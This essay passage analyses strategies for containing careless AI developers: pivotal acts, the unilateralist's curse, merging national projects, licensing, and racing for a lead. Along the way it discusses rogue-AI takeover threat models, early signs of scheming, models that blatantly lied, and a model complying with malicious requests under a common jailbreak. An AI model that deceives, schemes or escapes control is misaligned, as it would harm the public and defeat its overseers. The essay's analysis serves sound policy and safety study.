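A pivotal act has to reach the riskiest rivals. If it stopped four of the five developers but missed the one with a 20 per cent risk, the total risk would still be 20 per cent. Missing only a developer with a 2 per cent risk would leave a total of 2 per cent. The hardest projects to reach are likely to be secret ones and those protected by an army, and there is no reason to expect these to be the careful ones. The computer virus Stuxnet is a discouraging precedent. It was probably the work of two governments and had one kind of target in one country, yet it destroyed perhaps only a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

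The act's effect also has to last. Commenters on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* pointed out that burning every GPU would not be enough, because factories could make more. By then every government would regard the company as an enemy, so it would need an AI that could defend it against all the world's armed forces. It would probably also have to govern the world or control the people who did. One commenter concluded that such an AI would be hardly easier to make safe than one that people could trust with anything. This removes much of the plan's appeal, because a pivotal act was supposed to need only an AI that could do one limited task safely.

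Some defenders prefer a pivotal act that attacks nobody, in which an AGI would help create fast computer copies of human minds that could do a thousand years of thinking about alignment in a short time. But an AI skilled enough in neuroscience to do this might already be dangerously general. The copies also would not stop other projects by themselves. They would need to finish their alignment work before a rival built a dangerous AI, or persuade that rival to wait.

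Building things also takes time. An AGI might design a new machine in an hour, but its owners would still need factories, suppliers, workers and repeated tests when the first version failed. Outsiders would probably notice, and the nearest government might seize the AGI. Moving to a small friendly country would not help much if a larger one could take the AGI from there.

The same delays would slow down a rogue AI. If everything takes months, a pivotal act may be impossible but also unnecessary, because containment could work. If an AI can transform the world in days, a pivotal act may be possible, but so is a takeover by the first misaligned AI. Takeover could become possible well before a safe pivotal act does, because a careful developer must stop its rivals without starting a war or ruining the economy, while a rogue AI does not have to spare anyone.

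People's views on whether to take the gamble depend heavily on how bad they think the alternative is. Let R be the total risk if nobody attempts an act, a the chance that the attempt itself causes a global catastrophe, and b the chance that it fails without causing one. If a successful act ends the danger and a failed one leaves it unchanged, the attempt reduces the total risk only if

a + bR < R

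With R at 30.7 per cent, an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance of harmless failure would lower the total risk to 25.3 per cent. But if a failed attempt frightened other developers into racing and raised their combined risk to 45 per cent, the total would be 32.5 per cent, which is higher than if no attempt were made.

Someone who put R at 95 per cent would accept a far worse gamble. Even an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 25 per cent chance of harmless failure would lower the total chance of catastrophe from 95 to 74 per cent. Yudkowsky took a similar view in 2022, when he wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

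### The developer readiest to act

Weakest-link reasoning also applies to pivotal acts. If several developers could each perform one, they face the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues described, because an act can happen even if only one of them wrongly decides to go ahead.

Suppose an act would do more harm than good, perhaps because the AI is not really aligned or because the attempt would start a war. If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

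1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the formula for total risk from independent developers, with mistaken rescues in place of accidents. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of deciding wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. The table compares this with a majority vote that all the developers obey.

| Developers able to act | At least one wrongly acts | A majority wrongly votes to act |
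|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

The curse is a good answer to a defence of pivotal acts by the writer Scott Alexander. In a comment on Critch's first post, he agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act might be a bad idea, but thought that a good person who happened to end up with an AI capable of one should use it. He argued that good teams would not race each other under this norm, because each would be equally happy for another good team to act, and that bad people would ignore any norm against pivotal acts. He acknowledged that a team might act with a misaligned AI, but asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased in weighing that risk.

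In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the agent with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome. Good teams may also fail to recognise each other, in which case Tan's "saviour premium" would give each of them a reason to hurry.

A developer can correct for the curse by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else able to perform it had considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make agents in one simple case, where actions are as likely to be good as bad and estimates of their value are quite noisy. On a scale where the true values have a standard deviation of 1, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1.

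The 41 per cent figure applies only when the act is a mistake. If the act is a good idea and each of the five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly holding back, all five will do so only once in 100,000 cases. Shared blind spots would lower the 41 per cent figure, since a group of developers who make the same mistakes is less likely to include one who acts alone.

Defenders can also say that they mean only the first developer, in which case the table's first row applies. But it applies only until a second developer catches up, which could take a few months at the recent pace of AI development. And the first developer to declare its AGI safe enough for a pivotal act may well be the one that spent the least time checking, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

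A pivotal process can suffer from the curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If all five must agree and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, a good plan has a 41 per cent chance of failing. A majority vote cuts this to 0.9 per cent too, but only if the losing side obeys the result, so Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse still applies. A vote among the handful of developers able to act would also exclude nearly everyone the act would affect.

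History offers some support for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many people made important progress against the wishes of their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply, in part, that people may remember successful mavericks better than those who did harm.

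Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests that acting alone so often turns out well because institutions usually catch the mistakes. For example, a researcher who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little harm, because years of trials will reveal its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as a case that combines all three. Institutions would offer even less protection against a mistaken pivotal act, since its purpose is to settle the matter before any institution can.

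### Soares on giving the power back

If a pivotal act succeeded, a few people would hold enormous power. Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed this worry in a 2022 essay urging AGI developers not to leave their fingerprints on the future. He agreed that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration ought to manage the arrival of AGI. Since none existed, he thought the job of preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it, and he doubted that a committee would do it well.

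Soares wanted those people to do as little as possible with their power beyond ending the immediate danger, and then to hand the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He argued that modern people would be making a mistake if they fixed their own morality in place forever, however enlightened it seems to them, and that the Romans would have made a similar mistake by fixing theirs.

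He was fairly confident that the people in charge would hand over power. He argued that anyone able to align an AGI and end the danger would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people would tend to see why they should not rule. He added that all the serious alignment researchers he knew of were already trying to avoid deciding the future for everyone else.

That is better evidence about alignment researchers in 2022 than about the people who would control the AGI. By then, those people might be a company's chief executive, its investors or a government, and technical skill does not make anyone willing to give up power. Handing over power may also take a long time, because after a pivotal act someone would have to keep preventing new AGI projects until people knew how to build AGI safely, which could take decades. Defenders sometimes compare a pivotal act to putting out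 a fire before consulting the neighbours, but a fire brigade has the town's permission in advance and leaves when the fire is out.

### Who still defends pivotal acts

It is hard to find anyone who openly argued for a forcible pivotal act in 2025 or 2026. Soares now wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence, as he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*. Yudkowsky, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has also changed his advice. In a reply to the review of Christiano's disagreements, he wrote that humanity should "back off and augment", meaning stop AI research of this kind and make people more intelligent before trying again.

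This is less of a break with items 4 to 7 than it may seem. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2022 that a complete worldwide halt would remove the deadline, and he had always thought the AGI needed for a pivotal act would be extremely hard to align. Anyone who concludes that alignment is too hard to solve in time must also give up on a pivotal act, because nobody would have a safe AGI to perform it with.

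AI companies do not appear to be close to having a safe AGI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an insider who thought Anthropic was trying its best but said there was still no plan to align superintelligence and no clear sign of being on track for one.

Traces of the idea remain in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a post from March 2025. It asks how hard alignment will be when AI first becomes able to help with "ending the acute risk period", and whether Anthropic is ready for the possibility that a pause of ten years or more will be necessary. Neither question assumes that one company would use force.

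Some people may hold the view in private despite the lack of public support. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that every pivotal act he knew of was too unacceptable to propose openly, and a company planning one would have strong reasons to deny it. Rivals and governments could not easily check such a denial, so the fear that Critch described could arise even if nobody had a plan.

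## Merging a country's developers into one national project

A government can stop careless developers in its own country without a pivotal act. It can change the law, take over companies and control who buys chips, and it has police to enforce its decisions. It could merge the country's AGI developers into a single project, or close every developer except the leading one.

### How a merger would work

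A merger would stop developers in the same country from racing each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader skips precautions because a runner-up is close behind. Once the runner-up's engineers work for the same project, the leader can spend longer on tests without losing its lead to them.

The project would also have all the country's AI chips. If three equally large companies merged, the project could train its main model on a third of the chips and still move about as fast as each company did alone, leaving the rest for safety research. Or it could use all the chips to build a more capable model and get further ahead of foreign rivals. The government would probably choose safety research if it mainly feared accidents, or the larger lead if it mainly feared a foreign army.

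One safety standard would apply to all the work, so the careless company's managers would no longer decide how long to test a model or whether to ignore an odd result. This helps only if the project adopts something like the careful company's standard.

Merging developers would leave thieves fewer places to steal models from. A stolen model can undo the merger, because the thief becomes a new developer with no reason to follow the project's rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found that protecting models from determined states may be impossible without government help.

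However, a government can merge only the developers within its reach. An American merger could cover five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, if Google DeepMind counts as American. The other four are Chinese or French. They all have overall grades of D- or F, and they have four of the five lowest scores. The Chinese companies have mostly been months behind the leaders, so others may be able to contain their failures, but an American merger would not make them more careful.

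### Owning, merging and licensing

People sometimes use "nationalisation" for any large government role in AI. The possible arrangements differ in how many developers they leave.

| Arrangement | What the government does | Does it remove a careless developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Takes ownership of the companies | Only if it also merges or closes them |
| Government-led consortium | Directs one joint project by companies that stay private | Yes, if nobody may build the most capable AI outside it |
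| Public equity stake | Takes shares, perhaps with votes | No |
| Licensing | Decides who may train or release a model | Only if it refuses a licence and can enforce the refusal |

Government ownership does not determine how many AI developers a country has. If a government bought every AI company but let each keep running its own laboratory, there would be as many developers as before. A consortium could reduce the number of developers to one without any government ownership.

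The American government might not need the companies' consent. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president power to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. By reserving enough computing power for its own project, the government could in effect ban the largest training runs elsewhere. Whether it could do so in practice is debatable, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

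Licensing will usually work more like the minimum standard in the five-developer example, which lowered the total risk without shutting down any developer. Very strict licensing can resemble a merger in that one central body decides who may train which models, but it gives the government much less power, because the authority to block a model does not include the right to use it.

### Davidson and Hadshar's case for and against

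Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared one project with several in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). By "western" they mostly meant American, because they assumed that AGI would arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter. They looked at how a merger would change racing, information security and power concentration.

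Merging American companies into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could have restrained separate companies without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

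The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches humans and superintelligence. But China might merge its own developers in response, and perhaps do it more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The American project could lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

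A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might start serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar add that a merger can make the target larger. In their example, three companies with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000, any of whom might be a spy. They also thought the government could protect several companies at once, or order the companies to protect themselves.

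Power concentration decided the matter for them. With no American competitor, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing at the project. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably grow close to the government, which has limited attention and only one president. If five companies deal with the White House, each keeps some independence from it, but a single project would be much less likely to.

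Good design could reduce these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, or Congress could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a company sells its best products because it would otherwise lose customers, while a national project would do so only as long as the government kept the policy. Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a design they thought would keep working once the project became very powerful.

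They concluded that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, and that anyone very confident it would be good is mistaken. Their best guess was that it would probably be bad overall, because it would raise the risk of a coup and leave fewer people with a say in the future. They did not think it would reduce the risk of AI takeover enough to make up for this.

This is a judgement, and they acknowledged that they had not modelled how the risks compare. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do. They said they could change their minds if they learned that only a single project can be made secure, that regulation cannot restrain American companies, or that China lacks the chips to respond to a merger.

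One reader objected that the verdict depends entirely on the low estimate of AI takeover risk, since concentration of power among humans matters only if humans stay in power. The reply was that a merger could also raise the risk of takeover by worsening the race with China, and that some human dictatorships might be worse than extinction.

Other people favour planning for a merger because they think it will happen anyway. Training may become too expensive for more than one developer, the leader's AI may improve itself so fast that nobody can catch up, or the government may step in for national security. Davidson and Hadshar found none of these reasons convincing. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could stop a leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell somewhat weaker models to its competitors.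 The government could also work with several private companies, as it does when it buys weapons.

### One bad apple or one good one

The longest reply in the comments compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. One misaligned AGI may be enough to cause a catastrophe because attack is easier than defence. At the commenter's figure of 5 per cent risk per project, five independent projects have a total risk of 22.6 per cent. This holds even if the projects do not race each other, so regulation that only reduces racing would leave most of the problem in place.

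Davidson answered that one responsible developer might make the others safe. It could share a working alignment method, produce strong evidence that ordinary training leads to scheming, or show that safe development can make money. He thought a world where two of five projects have solved alignment would probably be safer than a world with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it.

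The two sides are disagreeing about containment. Suppose every project independently has a 40 per cent chance of building an aligned AGI. The chance of catastrophe is then:

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Any one project fails | 60% | 99% |
| Every project fails | 60% | 7.8% |

The top row is the weakest-link view, and the bottom row is Hirshleifer's best-shot case, in which one success protects everyone. Davidson thought the bottom row was closer to the truth for current AI and the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. A merger would then make the most sense at a late stage, when it would also hand over the most power.

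The commenter doubted that companies would share a valuable alignment method with their competitors. Some months later, the commenter pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the commenter, had used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers to demand safety. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

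Theft is closer to a true weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose the developer with the worst security. The commenter supposed that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. If there are three projects and the attacker has a 33 per cent chance against each, the chance of at least one theft is 70 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar answered that this comparison matters less than whether each project is secure enough, and they expected that the government could protect two to five projects to a high standard. With the commenter's hypothetical 50 per cent for a single project, three projects would be as secure as one if the government cut the chance of theft from each to about 21 per cent.

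Several readers noted that one project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree to a pause, an advantage the study had mostly left out. If the project's researchers found early signs of scheming, they could spend months investigating without an American rival overtaking them. This is a good argument if the people in charge want to stop. One reader expected the current American administration to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, in which case a merger would remove the companies that might have been more careful.

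### Centralising only the first stage of training

A proposal in the same discussion is meant to get the safety benefits of a merger without giving one organisation so much power. Developers first pre-train an AI model on an enormous amount of data, which gives it general abilities, and then train it further for particular tasks. Under the proposal, one national project would do all the pre-training of the most capable models and test them for catastrophic risks. The law would forbid the project to do almost anything else. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products from them and compete for customers.

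Only the national project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so American companies could not race each other to increase it. The project would have no products, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend profits on lobbying. The proposal leaves open whether these limits would hold. The project's staff would have the most capable models first, and they would need to build AI research agents from them to do the safety tests.

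How much safer this would be depends on which stage of training causes misalignment. If Hubinger is right that later training does not cause it, a careful pre-training project would deal with most of the danger. But if later training can cause it, as his critic argues, any of the private companies could be the careless developer. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to pause some of its most advanced reinforcement learning, which normally comes after pre-training, suggests that the later stages need oversight too.

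### Safety rules for a government project

One commenter thought it more useful to suppose the president has already decided on a merger and wants to know how to make it go well. Hastings-Woodhouse addresses much the same question, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, without taking a position on whether a merger is a good idea.

The paper asks the project's leaders to keep measuring how hard alignment is and to stay willing to give up the race if the evidence is bad. They should also plan from the beginning for what they will do with a finished AGI. Any plan to use its advantage should be non-violent and leave other countries their sovereignty, which Hastings-Woodhouse concedes may prove impossible. The project would have seven safety features:

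- Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the leadership promptly, with legal protection for whistleblowers.
- Both staff and leaders can halt work in an emergency, and each new stage of development needs positive evidence that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts approves or rejects major decisions, such as training a new model, with legal authority from Congress.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the work of the people who manage the risks.
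- A geopolitics division follows other countries' progress and prepares for events such as a theft, a threat of military action or an attempt to seize power inside the project.
- A research team develops ways to verify international limits on AI, possibly with controls built into chips.
- The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out the project's own research.

The reporting rules are the most detailed. Staff would test models at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. Staff would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The threshold for a report would be well below that for a pause, so leaders would have some warning.

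For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also challenge it anonymously through a representative.

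Fast reporting would help when one engineer has noticed a hidden fault that a manager would rather ignore. But someone also has to act on the report, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face. The board is meant to do this in a national project. It would have more authority than a company's safety committee, but a president who had promised to reach AGI first would nominate people to run the project and could put great pressure on the board. If several companies were developing AGI separately, one company's board could give way without affecting the others.

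### American policy in 2026

The American government has moved towards more control of AI companies, mostly for reasons other than the careless developer.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on their stock, payable in shares. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than 1,000 dollars.

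Sanders's main reasons for public ownership are wealth and democratic control. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and so owe the public a share. He also mentions the fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, with catastrophic results, and he wants the public to be able to slow the technology down. But under his bill, every developer would continue to exist. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both goals but prefers a different way of reaching them.

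A public stake could still make the race a little less intense. A shareholder that owns half of every rival has no strong reason to care which of them wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this low enmity in their model. But voters who receive a dividend might punish politicians who let the companies slow down.

President Donald Trump said in early June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that he called this making people "a partnership in this revolution". AP noted that Sam Altman had also shown interest in a public stake, but that Sanders's plan goes much further in its size and its influence over company decisions. The motive is again to share the gains, and such a stake would not remove any developer.

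Trump's executive order on AI, from the same month, has more to do with safety. It deals with the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, according to the Brennan Center (2026), so it mainly addresses what people could do with a dangerous model, whichever company built it. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that it creates a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

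The government soon began to decide who could use new models. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June Anthropic said the department had cleared it to release one of them, Mythos 5, to a small set of approved organisations. Both models were restored on 1 July. Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. Stratfor reported that OpenAI complied but did not want this to become the normal process.

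The stated reason for these decisions was security, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration was probably not very alarmed by Anthropic's model and was punishing a company that had tried to restrict military uses of its AI. If so, the case is a poor precedent for weakest-link reasoning, since Anthropic has the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and a government that can stop any developer can also stop the careful ones.

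Outsiders cannot easily check how officials choose. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August but did not publish it, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, and it is still unclear which models the framework covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. Companies cannot raise their standards to meet a rule they have not seen, so secrecy weakens the main way licensing could reduce risk.

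The cases so far have also concerned the release of models rather than their training, so they don't cover internal prototypes like the one in the attack on Hugging Face. Open-weight models are another gap. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters, so controls have to work at other points. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating such models.

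Calls for a national project have mostly come from people who want to win a race or speed up science. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to race to AGI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". CAFE reported that Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. A project with these aims might merge the careless developers with the careful ones, but it would have little reason to work at the careful developers' pace.

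### Is the Manhattan Project a good model?

The Manhattan Project appeals as a comparison to people who want a merger because it was a secret national programme that succeeded in about three years, but it did not merge competing developers. Wentworth pointed out in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's study that practically nobody in the West was working on an atomic bomb beforehand, so the project sped up the bomb's development by starting the work.

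Wentworth thought nuclear fusion was a better precedent. In the 1960s, many groups were trying different designs and learning quickly. Then supporters of one design, a ring-shaped reactor called a tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century, and in his view progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, and that the difficulty probably caused the centralisation. If Wentworth is right, a national AGI project would be slower than its supporters hope, which people who fear AGI might see as its main advantage. Davidson and Hadshar's side of the discussion was less keen on bureaucratic delay, because it also slows safety work.

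Secrecy would also be harder. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* contrasts the secluded wartime laboratories with today's race, which relies on mathematics and model designs that are already known. If a company were closed, its former engineers would still know how to train a model.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) criticises the wider habit of treating AI like nuclear weapons, but finds the comparison useful in one respect: it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and the heads of AI companies can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. A merger would not solve this problem if it moved the decision from several chief executives to one president.

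Gibbons argues that the comparison fails because nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a model. A bomb does harm when a government uses it, while the harm from a released model comes later, from whoever misuses it. Generals could keep what the Manhattan Project built under guard, but a national AGI project would face constant pressure to let hospitals, companies and the army use its work, and its safety standard would have to cover all those uses.

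Funding is another difference. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) quotes a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Private investors and borrowed money pay for much of today's AI, so a government that halted it could set off a financial crisis. Under full nationalisation, the government might reduce that risk by buying the investors out first, but taxpayers would then own a very expensive project that earned nothing while paused.

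## Racing for a lead large enough to slow down or to stop rivals

A government that merges its own developers still has to worry about foreign ones. Under a dominance strategy, a careful company or country deals with rivals by staying ahead of them. It builds a lead by buying more chips, guarding its methods and limiting rivals' access to both. It uses part of that lead to work on safety, perhaps by pausing development for six months to study a model that worries its engineers. It then uses its remaining lead to set terms for the other developers or to stop them.

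The time spent on safety comes out of the same lead that is supposed to impress the rivals. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and must stay at least d months ahead for rivals to accept its terms. The most time it can spend on safety is then

L − d

A developer that is 24 months ahead of its rivals and needs a 12-month lead to impose terms on them can spend a year on safety. If it is only six months ahead, it cannot impose terms even if it spends no time on safety. The plan also fails if the leader never uses its lead for safety, or if rivals respond by stealing its work, racing harder or attacking.

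### Two years or two months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this plan in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that if the United States is only two months ahead of China, it will have no margin for safety and will rush through the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point or move much of its computing power to alignment research.

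Once China could see that it would lose, America would offer it a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner took this idea from the history of nuclear weapons, in which America offered help with civilian nuclear technology as part of a bargain to stop the bomb from spreading.

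Aschenbrenner thinks China would have to accept because superintelligence would decide any war. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq, while a lead of two months would equal only about two years of ordinary progress.

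He also thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if the explosion is very fast. That would help a developer with a short lead, since d would be small too. But its engineers would have only weeks to align systems that were changing faster than anyone could test them.

Nobody has a lead of two years. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading ones in early 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause could use up that entire lead.

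Anthropic thinks the American lead over China could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028, mainly because China is short of chips. It cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese company Huawei at 4 per cent of that produced by the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese developers have stayed close, which Anthropic attributes to their talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, and training on the answers of American models. The longer lead depends on governments closing off the last three, and on Chinese engineers not finding other ways around the shortage.

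A careless rival could quickly erase a careful developer's lead by stealing its model, because the leader would already have done most of the work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a scale of security from level 1 to level 5, where a developer at level 5 can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. Most estimates put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any quick fix could get them to level 4 or 5 within months. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft, writing that if China stole an American model and was willing to take less care with it, China could go through the intelligence explosion faster and come out ahead.

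### Careless rivals and hostile ones

People who want a lead usually fear both that a careless rival might lose control of its AI, which is the danger in weakest-link reasoning, and that a hostile rival might keep control and use its AI to conquer or oppress people. One country could be both careless and hostile, but the two fears call for different policies.

| | Careless rival | Hostile rival |
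|---|---|---|
| What the leader fears | The rival's AI disobeys it | The rival's AI obeys it |
| What the rival wants | To avoid the disaster too | The outcome the leader fears |
| Effect of giving the rival safety methods | Lowers the danger | May make its AI a more reliable weapon |
| Best use of a lead | Safety research | Military strength |

There is a precedent for helping a rival be more careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. The Soviet Union was as hostile a rival as America has had, but neither side wanted a rogue officer to start a war.

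Aschenbrenner fears both careless and hostile rivals, but he writes much more about hostile ones. He describes a dictator whose robot army and police never disobey and whose rule might never end. He would presumably want America to win even if Chinese AI were perfectly safe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the passage. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American ones, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could leave the United States and its allies as the only countries with the most powerful AI, at least for a time.

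Carelessness matters more in Amodei's later statements. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he argued that if every company in the democracies stopped building powerful AI, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He argued that keeping chips from those countries would give the democracies extra time, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

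Anthropic similarly warned in a May 2026 paper that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent tests. The paper gives some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by an American government centre, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The difference is large, but these requests test whether criminals can misuse a model, so the results are weak evidence about which company would lose control of a much more capable one. Even the best American companies got only a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's index for preparing to prevent that.

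In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of relations with China, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that this was the commission's top recommendation. The commission was worried about a hostile rival. It asked for the first step of the dominance strategy, racing for a lead, but did not reserve any of that lead for safety, which is the part of the strategy meant to reassure people who fear an accident.

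### Founding a company to beat a worse one

Companies have reasoned the same way about each other. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December.

By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded Elon Musk in an email that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI company DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. The emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, are far more about a rival misusing AGI than about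 a rival losing control of it.

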